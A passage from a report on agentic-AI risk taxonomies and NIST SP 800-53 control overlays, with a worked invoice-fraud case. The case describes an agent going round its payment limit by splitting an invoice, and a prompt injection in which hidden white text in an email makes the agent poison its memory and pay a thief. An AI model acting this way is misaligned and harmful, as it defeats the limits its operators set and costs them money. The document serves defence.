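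The vendors' stated reasons are less self-interested. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a "fragmented landscape" in which existing frameworks offer partial solutions. It finds that ATLAS and OWASP's LLM list give limited treatment to agents and harmful content, and notes that NIST doesn't intend AI 100-2 to be exhaustive. Some of these criticisms were fair, and the second version of Cisco's framework covers failures that several other lists leave out. But publishing another framework also added to the fragmentation. Cisco sells AI security products, so a framework also advertises its expertise, though this doesn't prove that advertising was the motive.

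Smaller organisations were more open about what they had to offer. CubeCommons proposed its 47 vectors as a starting point for a federal catalogue of threats to agents. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) argued that NIST should recognise "behavioral safety" as a separate field of security. This argument about scope resembles Anthropic's and may well be right, but The Box Commons builds credentials for AI agents in that field and would gain customers if NIST agreed.

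Anthropic also has interests here. It told NIST that industry-led bodies can produce credible standards faster than traditional ones, citing the foundation to which it had donated MCP as an example. It also said this approach would help keep the main agent standards "under American stewardship", and that an international process would be harder to coordinate. This gives a US company a reason to prefer some venues over others, which companies elsewhere may not share.

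Some evidence suggests that commercial interests don't fully explain the lack of a single taxonomy. Banks and security companies belong to the MITRE research centre that helps expand ATLAS, so companies contribute to lists they don't own. Wallsten and Oh Lam also think the market is too fragmented for any one kind of company to dictate NIST's framework. That fragmentation may also slow agreement, because no company is large enough that the others would simply adopt the taxonomy it uses.

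### How CVE, CWE and ATT&CK became shared

Security specialists have agreed on common references before. Three of the most successful are Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) and ATT&CK, the catalogue on which MITRE modelled ATLAS.

| | What it identifies | First public version | Maintainer | Early funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Individual flaws in particular products | 1999 | MITRE, with many organisations that assign numbers | US government |
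| CWE | Types of weakness that lead to flaws | 2006 | MITRE, with outside contributors | US government |
| ATT&CK | Attackers' tactics and techniques | 2015 | MITRE | MITRE's own research |

Before CVE, security companies used different names for the same flaw, so a customer with two scanning tools couldn't easily tell whether they had found one problem or two. Two MITRE researchers proposed a common list in January 1999, and MITRE launched it that September with 321 entries. The list was already in use when NIST recommended it to federal agencies in 2002, which suggests that the lack of a mandate is not what is preventing agreement on a taxonomy for AI agents.

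CVE was also much easier to agree on, because it gives each flaw a number and a short description and leaves the classification to others. EchoLeak, the attack that made an AI assistant leak data, has a CVE number, so two people can be sure they mean the same flaw even if one calls it goal hijacking and the other a data leak. But the split invoice has no CVE number, because no particular product has a flaw that its maker could fix.

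CWE is a closer comparison because it consists of categories. MITRE published a first draft in 2006 and version 1.0 in 2008, and has revised it ever since. CWE has several "views" of the same entries, including one for software developers and one for researchers. This is good evidence that groups with different purposes can share a set of entries if each group can arrange them in its own way.

MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 to support its own research on detecting intruders and published it two years later. By about 2020, government alerts and commercial security products routinely cited its codes. Because ATT&CK described methods that attackers had already used, contributors could settle many arguments by looking at real intrusions. Records of real attacks involving AI agents are still sparse, and many of the best-known cases are researchers' demonstrations.

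All three had one stable maintainer that didn't sell security products. They also had steady funding for years, although in April 2025 the US government extended MITRE's contract for CVE only hours before it was due to expire. MITRE, OWASP and NIST could each plausibly maintain an agent taxonomy, but three candidates may be harder to unite behind than one. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for a database of AI vulnerabilities like CVE and for an extension of ATLAS, which would build on what MITRE already does.

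### Signs of convergence

The lists are becoming more alike in content, though not in wording. In Wallsten and Oh Lam's reading, indirect prompt injection was the leading threat across the responses to NIST. Both Cisco and the three US agencies introduced categories in 2026 for agents that go wrong without an attacker. TechNet also told NIST about agents that are "well-functioning but misaligned", which is close to Anthropic's missing category.

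Publishers also increasingly refer to each other's work. OWASP's LLM list links its entries to nine other frameworks, and the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA marks many of its recommendations with codes from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Respondents to NIST repeatedly cited the same few documents, including ATLAS, OWASP's lists and SP 800-53. Siskind and colleagues want federal purchasing rules to include OWASP's principle of "least agency", giving an agent only the autonomy its task requires.

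NIST has also held a workshop with about 140 experts as a step towards a narrower taxonomy, covering only the tools that agents use. It is meant to let developers describe their systems and outsiders report flaws in the same terms. People may find it easier to agree on tools than on risks, because they can identify a payment tool whether or not anyone has misused it.

### One taxonomy or several

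The best argument for a single taxonomy is that every additional list creates more work for everyone who has to translate between them. If there are *n* lists and each pair needs its own crosswalk, the number of crosswalks is:

n × (n − 1) / 2

Mapping every pair of lists to each other takes 10 crosswalks for five lists and 28 for eight. Each revision to one of the eight lists means checking seven crosswalks. At the rate of revision in 2025 and 2026, some of the 28 would nearly always be out of date. A single taxonomy would need no crosswalks, and it would let companies, insurers and regulators add up incidents from different sources.

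But a single taxonomy would also spread its mistakes to everyone. If every company had adopted NIST's AI 100-2 when it came out in March 2025, they would all have had a good vocabulary for attacks but no category for misuse of an agent's tools or for honest errors. The other lists exposed those gaps, probably faster than one committee would have. CWE has corrected its mistakes for years without splitting into rival lists, but its maintainers had decades of ordinary software flaws to learn from.

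Keeping several lists lets each suit its users and lets people drop categories that work poorly. The strongest objection is that crosswalks between lists lose information. For example, someone who links Cisco's "excessive agency" to OWASP's because the names match will connect something an agent did with a flaw in its design. Good crosswalks also take skilled work, and publishers have more reason to promote their own list than to maintain links to a rival's.

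Linking every list to a common reference, instead of to every other list, would reduce the work. Eight lists would then need eight crosswalks, and a revision to one list would affect only one crosswalk. But each translation would take two steps and could lose meaning at both. "Jailbreak" might map to a broad reference category such as "malicious instructions", which then maps to "indirect prompt injection" in another list, although the two attacks need different defences.

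The precedents suggest that the common reference should contain facts about incidents rather than another set of risk categories. For the invoice fraud, the facts would include what the agent did, which tool it used, what it had permission to do, and who, if anyone, instructed it. An insurer could then count the case as a $4,200 loss and a developer as a prompt injection, and both would know they were counting the same payment. Companies would still have to agree on which facts to record, which is probably easier than agreeing on what "rogue" means, and many would be reluctant to share those facts.

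## NIST's control families and its overlays for AI systems

Safeguards are more standardised than risks, because many organisations already take their controls from one catalogue, NIST's SP 800-53. But NIST wrote it for all kinds of information systems, so it gives little advice on applying a control to an AI agent. NIST plans to supply that advice through overlays, which are sets of controls selected and adapted for one kind of system or use. It plans to produce the overlay for agents last.

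### The control families

NIST intends SP 800-53 to cover human errors, natural disasters and structural failures as well as hostile attacks. It may therefore contain a safeguard against misreading an invoice, even though NIST's attack taxonomy and MITRE's ATLAS have no entry for that mistake.

The current version of NIST's control catalog, SP 800-53, is release 5.2.0 of Revision 5, from August 2025. The controls fill about 350 pages, including around 40 on access control. When NIST published Revision 5 in 2020, it added a family for supply chain risks. It also stopped specifying whether "the system" or "the organization" must satisfy each control, so a company can often meet a control with software, a staff procedure or both.

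Eight of the 20 families seem most relevant to agents. The table gives one control from each.

| Family | Example control | What it requires | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access Control (AC) | AC-06, Least Privilege | Give people and software only the access their tasks need | The agent can read supplier records but not payroll |
| Audit and Accountability (AU) | AU-02, Event Logging | Decide which events to log | The log includes every tool call and the email that preceded it |
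| Configuration Management (CM) | CM-07, Least Functionality | Turn off functions the system does not need | The agent has no tool for running code |
| Identification and Authentication (IA) | IA-09, Service Identification and Authentication | Verify a service's identity before communicating with it | The agent verifies the payment service before sending it an account number |
| Incident Response (IR) | IR-04, Incident Handling | Be able to detect, contain and recover from incidents | Staff can suspend the agent and ask the bank to recall a payment |
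| System and Communications Protection (SC) | SC-07, Boundary Protection | Monitor and control traffic at the system's boundaries | The agent can connect only to the mail server and the payment service |
| System and Information Integrity (SI) | SI-10, Information Input Validation | Check that inputs are valid | Software rejects an invoice that has no matching purchase order |
| Supply Chain Risk Management (SR) | SR-04, Provenance | Record where components came from and who has changed them | The company knows who wrote each of the agent's tools |

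The other 12 families cover:

- training, personnel security and physical protection
- planning, programme management and contingency planning
- maintenance, storage media and the purchase of systems
- risk assessment, security assessment and personal data

They still apply to a company that runs agents, but they have less to do with what an agent can do from one minute to the next.

US government documents now use "SI" for "super intelligence" as well as for the NIST control family. The "SI control incident" that NIST, NSA and CISA define is therefore an incident involving control of an AI system, and it need not involve any control from the SI family.

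### How a control is written

AC-06, Least Privilege, shows the usual structure of a control. The identifier gives the family and the control's place in it. (Some NIST publications drop the zero and write AC-6.) The control statement requires that users, and software acting for them, get only the access they need for their assigned tasks. A discussion explains the control without adding requirements. Related controls and references follow. NIST defines related controls as those that affect or support the control's implementation, address a related outcome or appear in the discussion.

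Many controls also have enhancements, which add to the base control and have a second number in brackets. AC-06(07), Review of User Privileges, requires an organisation to check whether users still need their access and to remove any they don't. Applied to agents, it could have helped in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's example, where the company reviewed its procurement agent's permissions only at launch.

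AC-06(07) has two blanks for the organisation to fill in, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters: how often to review access, and whose access to review. The invoice agent's company might write "every three months" and "all employees and AI agents". A company that writes "every five years" and "all employees" could also report having AC-06(07), so an auditor should read the parameters as well as the control number.

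### Baselines and tailoring

Few organisations need every control, so NIST publishes three starting sets, called baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems in a companion document, SP 800-53B. A system's impact level depends on how much damage a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. The invoice agent is probably a moderate-impact system, since false payments could seriously damage the company but are unlikely to destroy it. A fourth baseline, for privacy, applies at every impact level.

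Choosing the wrong impact level can remove important safeguards. AC-06 is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one, so a company that rates its agent as low-impact could follow the baseline fully without applying least privilege.

A baseline is only a starting point. The organisation then adjusts it, which NIST calls tailoring. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, describe four ways to tailor a control:

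- decide where it applies, for example by leaving out controls for wireless networks if the agent doesn't use one
- substitute a compensating control, such as a daily manual review if the payment service can't send automatic alerts
- fill in the parameters
- add detail about how to implement it

An overlay saves organisations that use the same kind of system much of the work of tailoring a control baseline themselves. It can add, change or remove controls, and any group can write one. NIST's AI overlays will be voluntary, and NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

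### How NIST builds an AI overlay

NIST (2026) set out its three-step method in an annotated outline released on 8 January 2026. The outline's sample controls are for predictive AI, and its two example uses are forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. NIST describes the method as one for the whole series, so the agent overlay should follow it too.

NIST maps the attacks in its AI 100-2 taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53. An attack usually requires several controls. In an illustrative example, Pillitteri and Vassilev link model poisoning to more than ten. These include least privilege, which limits who can change the model, and integrity checks, which can reveal that someone has changed it.

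Second, NIST identifies which of these controls the organisation should already have. It assumes that the AI system is moderate-impact, and that the organisation has implemented the whole moderate baseline and has a working process for managing security risks. These are large assumptions for a mid-sized company that has never used SP 800-53. NIST said it would revisit the baseline assumption and asked for comments on it.

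Third, NIST tailors the controls for the AI system. It may recommend parameters, change a control's wording or add guidance to its discussion section. It also records which attacks each control addresses and at what stage of the system's life the control applies.

The outline's summary table has 11 sample controls. The attack codes below come from AI 100-2, where 03, for example, marks the privacy group.

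| Control | In the moderate baseline? | What NIST advises for predictive AI | Attack codes (NISTAML) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Yes | Limit the access of models and data pipelines as well as people | .011, .013 |
| CM-02, Baseline Configuration | Yes | Include the model, its data and its software libraries in the approved configuration | .024, .026 |
| CM-04, Impact Analyses | Yes | Check how even small changes affect the model's behaviour | .022 |
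| RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Yes | Scan AI components at deployment and after significant changes | .024, .026 |
| SA-11(02), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | No | Keep track of threats to the model, its data and its tools | .013, .022, .05, .051 |
| SA-15(01), Quality Metrics | No | Deploy a model only if it meets set standards | .022 |
| SA-15(08), Reuse of Threat and Vulnerability Information | No | Apply lessons from earlier AI systems | .022 |
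| SC-05(03), Detection and Monitoring (denial of service) | No | Watch for uncontrolled queries and unusual activity | .031 |
| SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration | No | Stop people from extracting the model or its training data | .03, .031, .032, .033, .034 |
| SI-03(08), Detect Unauthorized Commands | No | Check inputs for system commands | .026 |
| SI-04(02), Automated Tools and Mechanisms for Real-Time Analysis | Yes | Watch for attempts to subvert the model or learn how it works | .031 |

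Six of the 11 safeguards are outside the moderate baseline, which NIST assumes is already in place. An organisation that has implemented only the baseline would still lack these six, so it can't treat compliance as proof that its AI system is secure. The other five are in the baseline, but NIST includes them because they need AI-specific guidance.

All six additions are enhancements of existing controls, not new safeguards for AI. NIST leaves the requirements of all 11 controls unchanged, except to fill in one parameter for RA-05, and otherwise only adds to the discussions. This is consistent with NIST's view that AI needs much the same controls as other software. But NIST chose the 11 as examples, so the proportion may change in the full overlay. NIST lists another 48 controls and enhancements for possible inclusion and invites suggestions for new ones.

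Neither list includes any controls from the incident response family or the identification and authentication family. NIST may be relying on the baseline for these, which is reasonable for a model that predicts equipment failures. An overlay for agents would need to cover both in more detail, because agents act under their own identities or someone else's, and someone has to be able to stop them.

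Some of the links to attacks also look provisional. SC-05(03) protects against denial of service, which is an attack on availability, but its only attack code is from the privacy group. The guidance for SI-04(02) mentions poisoning, but its only attack code is also from the privacy group, so a security team searching the outline for a poisoning code would miss this control.

### The entry for least privilege

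The entry for AC-06 is the most useful one for people who deploy agents, because NIST mentions agents in it.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Control | AC-06, Least Privilege |
| In the moderate baseline | Yes |
| Lifecycle phase | Continuous |
| Assumption | The organisation may manage access to the AI system through its company-wide system for identities and credentials |
| Added discussion | Give users, services, models and pipelines the minimum access they need. Apply this to non-human identities, including AI agents, and to data. Consider giving training pipelines, running models and monitoring agents unique identities that nothing else shares. Limit service accounts to specific data, model files and computing resources. Expect the necessary permissions to change over the system's life. |
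| Attack codes | NISTAML.011 (model poisoning) and NISTAML.013 (data poisoning) |

For the invoice agent, the advice about identities would mean giving it its own account instead of an employee's login. The log would then show whether the agent or the employee made a payment. The company could also remove the agent's access without locking the employee out.

Both attack codes describe attacks that damage a model or its data and so make the system less usable. An agent version would also have to cover indirect prompt injection, where the model is intact but follows instructions in a stranger's email. The invoice agent's company is more worried about this kind of attack. Least privilege helps here too, because the agent can still do only what its permissions allow. Predictive systems don't usually take instructions from text, so it makes sense that NIST left prompt injection out of this entry.

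### Where the project stands

NIST (2025) announced the project's concept paper on 14 August 2025. The paper proposed five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and controls for AI developers. The January outline combines the two agent cases in one volume and puts that volume last.

| Volume | Subject | Planned public draft | Published by early December 2026 |
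|---|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | By April–June 2026 | Parts of the January outline |
| IR 8605A | Predictive AI | By April–June 2026 | Parts of the January outline |
| IR 8605B | Generative AI | During 2026 and 2027 | Nothing |
| IR 8605C | AI developers | During 2026 and 2027 | Nothing |
| IR 8605D | Single agents and multi-agent systems | During 2026 and 2027 | Nothing |

NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027, "pending available resources". It has already missed two targets. It first hoped to issue a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, and then moved the first two drafts to the third quarter. At the end of May 2026, the publication list for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* contained only AI 100-2.

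No draft of any IR 8605 volume seems to have appeared since. In early December 2026, the newest document on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was still the January outline. The page listed both agent use cases as proposals and had no agent overlay.

The page has a new title because NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The project's abbreviation changed from COSAiS to COSIS. NIST did not alter earlier documents, so a search for the overlays needs to include both names.

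Two other NIST publications have similar names but different purposes. The AI Risk Management Framework helps organisations consider trustworthiness when they design, develop, use and evaluate AI, and it covers much more than security. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), released as a preliminary draft, organises AI security by the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the profile lacked guidance for AI systems that direct other AI systems.

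### Whether AI agents can use the same controls as other software

The project assumes that controls for AI "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software", as Pillitteri and Vassilev put it. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives two reasons: the security of an AI system is closely tied to the security of the computers and networks it runs on, and many organisations already have the staff and procedures to implement SP 800-53 and check the results.

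This view fits much of the invoice agent. Its mailbox, supplier database, credentials and connection to the payment service are all ordinary software. A payment service that rejects any single payment above $5,000 will do so whether the request comes from a person, a simple script or a manipulated model. Restrictions like this are enforced outside the model, so they don't depend on predicting what the model will do.

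The main objection is that an agent's code doesn't determine its behaviour. NIST, NSA and CISA say that control incidents raise considerations "beyond established cybersecurity best practice" because agents are nondeterministic (the same input can lead to different actions) and can act on their own. This makes some controls less effective, such as CM-02, which requires an organisation to keep an approved configuration of its system. With ordinary software, an unchanged configuration is fairly good evidence that the program will behave as it did in testing. But the invoice agent could keep the same model, tools and settings and still act differently because it has read a new email or stored a false account number.

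Checking inputs is also harder. In the guidance for SI-03(08), NIST recommends looking for system commands much as software detects SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands into a form. SQL is a formal language, so programmers can keep commands separate from data. But an email to the invoice agent is in ordinary English, and "please use our new account from now on" could be a supplier's request or a thief's instruction. The comparison to SQL injection is reasonable for many predictive systems but would be a poor guide for the agent overlay.

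In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), who helped present the overlay project, makes a more general argument against relying on fixed defences. The argument extends a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem in which any program that checks whether statements are true will fail to confirm some true ones. Vassilev applies the same logic to prompts and proves that no set of guardrails can enforce a policy against every adversarial prompt. These guardrails include filters on training data, safety training for the model, and programs that screen its output or restrict its tools.

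The proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but it doesn't show that an attacker could find it or how much damage it would do. The proof also matters less for limits that don't depend on separating good requests from bad ones. For example, paying from a separate account that holds little money caps the loss regardless of the prompt.

NIST (2026) presented the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. SP 800-53 already has controls for this, including CA-07 (Continuous Monitoring) and SI-04 (System Monitoring), both of which are among the 48 candidates for the predictive overlay. The proof is therefore a good reason to keep monitoring and updating an agent after approving it, but not to abandon the catalogue.

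NIST's premise looks mostly right about which controls a company needs, but less reliable about how well they will work. Controls on what an agent can access carry over well from other software, while those that depend on testing its behaviour or recognising bad input carry over less well. Even access controls may need stricter settings, because NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. An employee might never notice that a shared folder contains the finance director's password, but an agent searching for a way to finish its task could find and use it.

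The outline deals with systems that mostly make predictions, so it can't settle the question. The test will be whether NIST can write the agent volume without changing the controls' requirements.

### What an attack taxonomy leaves out

NIST's method starts with a list of attacks, so it has no starting point for a harmful action that nobody told the agent to take. The split $8,000 invoice, for example, has no attack code to map. The split could also have happened with AC-06 correctly implemented, since the agent needs permission to make payments below $5,000 and used no other permission.

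SP 800-53 contains controls that could help with both failures. AC-03(02), Dual Authorization, requires two people to approve actions the organisation specifies. The company could apply it to any invoice above $5,000, even if the agent splits it into several payments. For the agent that reads $1,500 as $4,500, SI-15, Information Output Filtering, requires a check that a program's output matches what the organisation expects. Software could compare each payment with the purchase order. However, someone who starts with AI 100-2 has no reason to look up these controls for either failure.

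The outline includes some failures that involve no attacker. Under SC-05(03), NIST warns that a model could overload itself through uncontrolled updates, and under CM-04 it mentions bias and drift (a gradual change in a model's behaviour). These additions are sensible, but the outline covers such failures only if its writers happen to think of them while writing about something else.

A new edition of the taxonomy will help with attacks on agents by indexing them separately, which AI 100-2 does not do. NIST (2026) released the draft under a new number, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026, and Vassilev and colleagues are accepting comments until 18 December. NIST will have to check whether the codes in the January outline still match. The new edition is still a taxonomy of attacks, so the split invoice will probably remain outside it.

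Other NIST work is already broader in scope. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. The report covers harms from malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks. The October guidance on control incidents goes further by recommending safeguards, but it labels them with codes from the Cybersecurity Framework rather than SP 800-53. Its advice to limit an agent's access is therefore coded PR.AA-05, although it is essentially the same as AC-06.

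NIST could fill the gap by adding a second starting list to the agent volume, covering actions an agent might take without being instructed to, such as exceeding a spending limit, deleting records or contacting outsiders. It could then map each action to controls, as it does with attacks. A company doesn't have to wait until 2027 to do this, because it can write its own overlay using the catalogue and baselines that are already available.

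## How to link a risk to controls, with a worked example

A company that writes its own overlay has to decide which controls address which risks and record those decisions well enough for others to check. NIST's method for recording links between security documents works well for linking one set of requirements to another, but a company has to adapt it for risks.

### Four styles of link

Scarfone and colleagues, who wrote the method for NIST, describe four styles of link.

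| Style | What a link records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept crosswalk | Two entries are related | AC-05, Separation of Duties, is related to AC-06, Least Privilege |
| Supportive relationship | One entry helps to achieve another, or the two match or conflict | AU-02 supports AU-12, because a company must choose which events to log before it can log them |
| Set theory relationship | How much two entries have in common | A rule on physical access to "assets" is a superset of one on physical access to "data and devices" |
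| Structural relationship | One entry is part of another | AC-06(07) belongs to AC-06 |

A crosswalk takes the least work and is enough when the aim is only to point readers to more information. The lists of related controls in SP 800-53 are crosswalks.

A supportive link can carry one of three extra labels. "Example of" means the first entry is one of several ways to achieve the second. "Integral to" means the second can't be achieved without the first. "Precedes" means the first has to come earlier but isn't part of the second, as with AU-02 and AU-12. The labels help whoever pays for the safeguards tell which are optional ("example of") and which are necessary ("integral to").

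A set theory link has five possible values: equal, subset, superset, intersecting or unrelated. It also needs a rationale, which can be syntactic (comparing the wording), semantic (comparing the meaning) or functional (comparing the results of carrying out each entry). The rationale can change the value. For example, two NIST frameworks have almost identical entries on managing credentials, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The entries only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal when compared by meaning if both words cover the same people.

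Structural links are the most objective because they copy a document's own hierarchy. But they don't show whether the lower-level entry is required. For example, a company can satisfy AC-06 without adopting AC-06(07).

It is worth recording the details of a link at the start, while the person who made it still remembers the reason for it. Anyone can delete the details later to produce a crosswalk, but adding them to an existing crosswalk means reading both documents again.

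### Why "related to" tells an implementer so little

Open Security Architecture, a website about security design, lists 165 ATT&CK techniques that AC-05 mitigates. The list comes from a mapping by CTID, MITRE's research centre. It could help an analyst find the controls relevant to a technique, but someone implementing AC-05 would still not know which duties to separate.

One example in *AC-5*, a guide from the security company UpGuard, would help the company more than all 165 links. The guide lists "creating vendor records and approving vendor payments" as conflicting duties, and the invoice agent does both, since it stores suppliers' bank details and pays their invoices.

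A bare link also doesn't show how much a control helps. AC-05 and AU-12 are both related to invoice fraud, but AC-05 can stop a payment to a thief, while AU-12, which requires a system to generate audit records, leaves a record of it. A company with only AU-12 in place could mark the risk as covered and still lose the money.

Scarfone and colleagues recommend writing down five things before making any links: who will use them, why, what kinds of entry they connect, in which direction, and how exhaustive they will be. The invoice agent's company could do this in two sentences: "Our security team and auditor need to know which of our controls prevent, detect, limit or help us recover from each risk in the register. We record only the strongest direct links." NIST advises the limit in the second sentence because a map that includes every weak connection becomes too large to use.

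### Linking by what the control does

Set relationships suit two control lists because both contain the same kind of item. A company that already meets one standard can use them to see where a requirement in another standard is the same or goes slightly further.

Relationships such as "subset of" and "intersects with" don't suit a risk and a control. "Memory & Context Poisoning" can't be a subset of "Information Input Validation", because the first is a way for things to go wrong and the second is a safeguard. Choosing "intersects with" because both entries mention malicious input would accurately describe their wording but wouldn't help anyone choose a safeguard.

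Supportive links fit better. A company can rewrite a risk as an objective that a control can support, such as "no supplier's bank details change without a phone call". But the label "supports" doesn't distinguish between a rule that blocks a change made without a call, a log that records it and a backup that reverses it.

Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their styles give no way to map a technology's components to threats and countermeasures. They allow custom styles for such cases. A simple custom style for risks would record the control's function:

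- **Prevent:** the control stops the event. A rule blocks any change to bank details until somebody has phoned the supplier.
- **Detect:** the control reveals the event. An employee reads the log and notices a new account number.
- **Limit:** the control reduces the damage. The agent pays from an account that holds little money.
- **Recover:** the control helps to undo the damage. The company asks its bank to recall the payment.

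A control's function, such as prevention or detection, depends on which event the link names. Suppose an employee reviewing the log notices a false account number six days before the next payment to that supplier. The review has detected a change to the agent's memory and prevented a payment to the thief. Labeling the link only "detective control" would lose that distinction.

### What a usable link records

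The next table shows the fields a company would need, filled in for one link. The test result and strength score are illustrative, as are all scores and rates for the invoice agent below.

| Field | Entry for one link |
|---|---|
| Risk and version | ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning, in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 |
| Control and version | AC-04, Information Flow Enforcement, in SP 800-53 release 5.2.0 |
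| Function | Prevent |
| Strength | 2 on a scale from 0 to 2 |
| Part of the system | The connection between incoming email and long-term memory |
| Rationale | An email cannot change a supplier's account number until an employee has phoned the supplier |
| Evidence | Testers sent 50 emails asking for new bank details, and none changed the record without a phone call |
| Owner | The head of accounts payable |

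The versions matter because both lists change. In August 2025, NIST revised SI-07(12), Integrity Verification, and added three controls or enhancements to the catalogue. A link that gives only the code "SI-07(12)" doesn't show which text its author read. CTID made its links for AC-05 for version 16.1 of ATT&CK, but Open Security Architecture lists them for version 20.0. Carrying a link forward to a new version keeps its codes current, but somebody still has to check that the link makes sense.

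The entries in NIST's outline for its AI overlays include some of these fields but not function or strength, so a reader can't tell whether least privilege prevents model poisoning or only limits the damage. NIST could supply the function, but not the evidence or the owner, because those are specific to each organisation.

The rationale is probably the most valuable field, and it is also the easiest to leave out. It lets an auditor who disagrees with a link explain why without repeating the analysis. Scarfone and colleagues also suggest that other experts review a sample of the links before anyone completes the rest. For the invoice agent, someone from accounts could review five links, since the security team may not know how staff actually verify bank details.

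### Storing links in a machine-readable format

A spreadsheet is enough for one agent. A company with dozens of agents and several standards to meet may want software to maintain the links, which requires a consistent format. One such format is NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), which represents control catalogues and related documents as structured files. NIST already produces a version of SP 800-53 from OSCAL data, so a link can point to the exact control in a machine-readable file.

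NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer* describes the part of OSCAL that stores mappings. Each mapping file identifies a source document and a target document, then lists pairs of entries and how they are related. It also records where the mapping came from, including whether a person made it, whether it is complete, who is responsible for it and how confident they are.

NIST illustrates the relationships with two controls about TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic. The first requires "TLS" and the second requires "TLS version 1.2 or above". Under the syntactic method, the first control is a subset of the second, because the second includes the same requirement and adds a minimum version. Under the functional method, the first is a superset of the second, because four versions of TLS would satisfy the first and only two would satisfy the second.

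Both answers are reasonable. But a system that uses TLS 1.0 passes the first control and fails the second, and a reader who saw only "superset" might assume that any system that passes the first also passes the second. OSCAL files therefore record the method along with the relationship.

Once the links are in this form, software can list the requirements that have no match and find every link that a revised control affects. If NIST rewrites AC-04, the company can list the risks to reconsider without searching its documents by hand. The software can't check whether a link is correct.

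OSCAL mappings connect controls to controls, which is their main drawback for agent risks. NIST's *Control Mapping Model v1.2.3 XML Format Index* describes the format as a way to relate one collection of controls to another, and its relationships are the set theory ones. A company could enter its risks as if they were a catalogue of controls and add custom properties for function and strength. Its own software could then use the file, but other organisations' software would ignore or misread those properties unless everyone agreed on their meaning.

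Machine-readable links can be used for automated checks as well as record-keeping. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) encodes 20 SP 800-53 controls and OWASP's ten agent risks as rules that software checks while agents hand work to one another.

### The invoice fraud step by step

The company should split the fraud into steps before choosing controls, because different controls work at different steps. In this version, the thief hides an instruction in an email, and the payment follows a week later.

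| Step | What happens | Closest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An email in a supplier's name arrives with an instruction in white text on a white background, and the scaffolding passes all of it to the model | LLM01, Prompt Injection |
| 2 | The model follows the hidden instruction | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack |
| 3 | The agent replaces the supplier's account number in long-term memory | ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning |
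| 4 | A week later, a genuine invoice for $4,200 arrives and the agent looks up the account number | ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning |
| 5 | The agent sends $4,200 to the thief | ASI02, Tool Misuse & Exploitation |
| 6 | The supplier asks for its money, and staff try to work out what happened | None |

Steps 3 and 4 share a tag because OWASP's entry covers both planting false information and its later effects. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* says the risk can trigger harmful behaviour across sessions. Tool misuse fits step 5 better than privilege abuse (ASI03) because the agent uses its own access for a task it normally performs, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes poisoned inputs among the causes of tool misuse.

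Step 6 has no tag, so a company that chose controls only by looking up the tags could reach this step without the records it needs.

The week between steps 3 and 4 also affects the choice of controls. By the time the genuine invoice arrives, the thief's email is no longer in the model's context, and a filter on incoming email would find nothing wrong with the invoice. But the company has had a week to notice the false number.

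### Choosing the controls

Seven controls look relevant from their titles. The company still has to read the full text of each one, because some titles suggest broader requirements than the controls contain.

| Control | What it requires | How the company applies it |
|---|---|---|
| SI-10, Information Input Validation | Check that inputs are valid | Software removes hidden text from emails and rejects account numbers in the wrong format |
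| SI-07, Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity | Detect unauthorised changes | Software checks every night that nobody has tampered with the memory file |
| AC-04, Information Flow Enforcement | Enforce rules about where information can travel | New bank details reach memory only after an employee phones the supplier, and the agent can send email only to addresses on file |
| AC-05, Separation of Duties | Identify conflicting duties and set access to keep them apart | The payment service holds the first payment to any new account until a second employee releases it |
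| AC-06, Least Privilege | Give people and software only the access their tasks need | The agent pays from an account that holds at most $10,000 |
| AU-12, Audit Record Generation | Produce records of chosen events | The log shows every memory change and payment, with the email that preceded it |
| IR-04, Incident Handling | Be able to detect, contain and recover from incidents | Staff can suspend the agent and ask the bank to recall a payment |

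SI-10 is weaker against this fraud than its title suggests. NIST's example is a field that accepts numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects "387" or "abc". The thief's account number is in the right format, so it passes. Removing white text helps, but the thief could write the same request in visible text. An enhancement, SI-10(05), restricts inputs to trusted sources, which would stop emails from strangers but not from a thief who has taken over the supplier's real mailbox.

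SI-07 covers unauthorised changes, so it only partly addresses memory poisoning. An ordinary integrity check would catch an intruder who edited the memory file directly, but it couldn't distinguish the false account number from any other update, because the agent has permission to write to its own memory.

AC-04 fits the problem much better. NIST explains that it governs where information can travel, rather than who can access it. The invoice agent needs to read emails and use stored bank details, so removing either kind of access would stop it from working. The danger is that an account number could pass from an email into the stored bank details unchecked.

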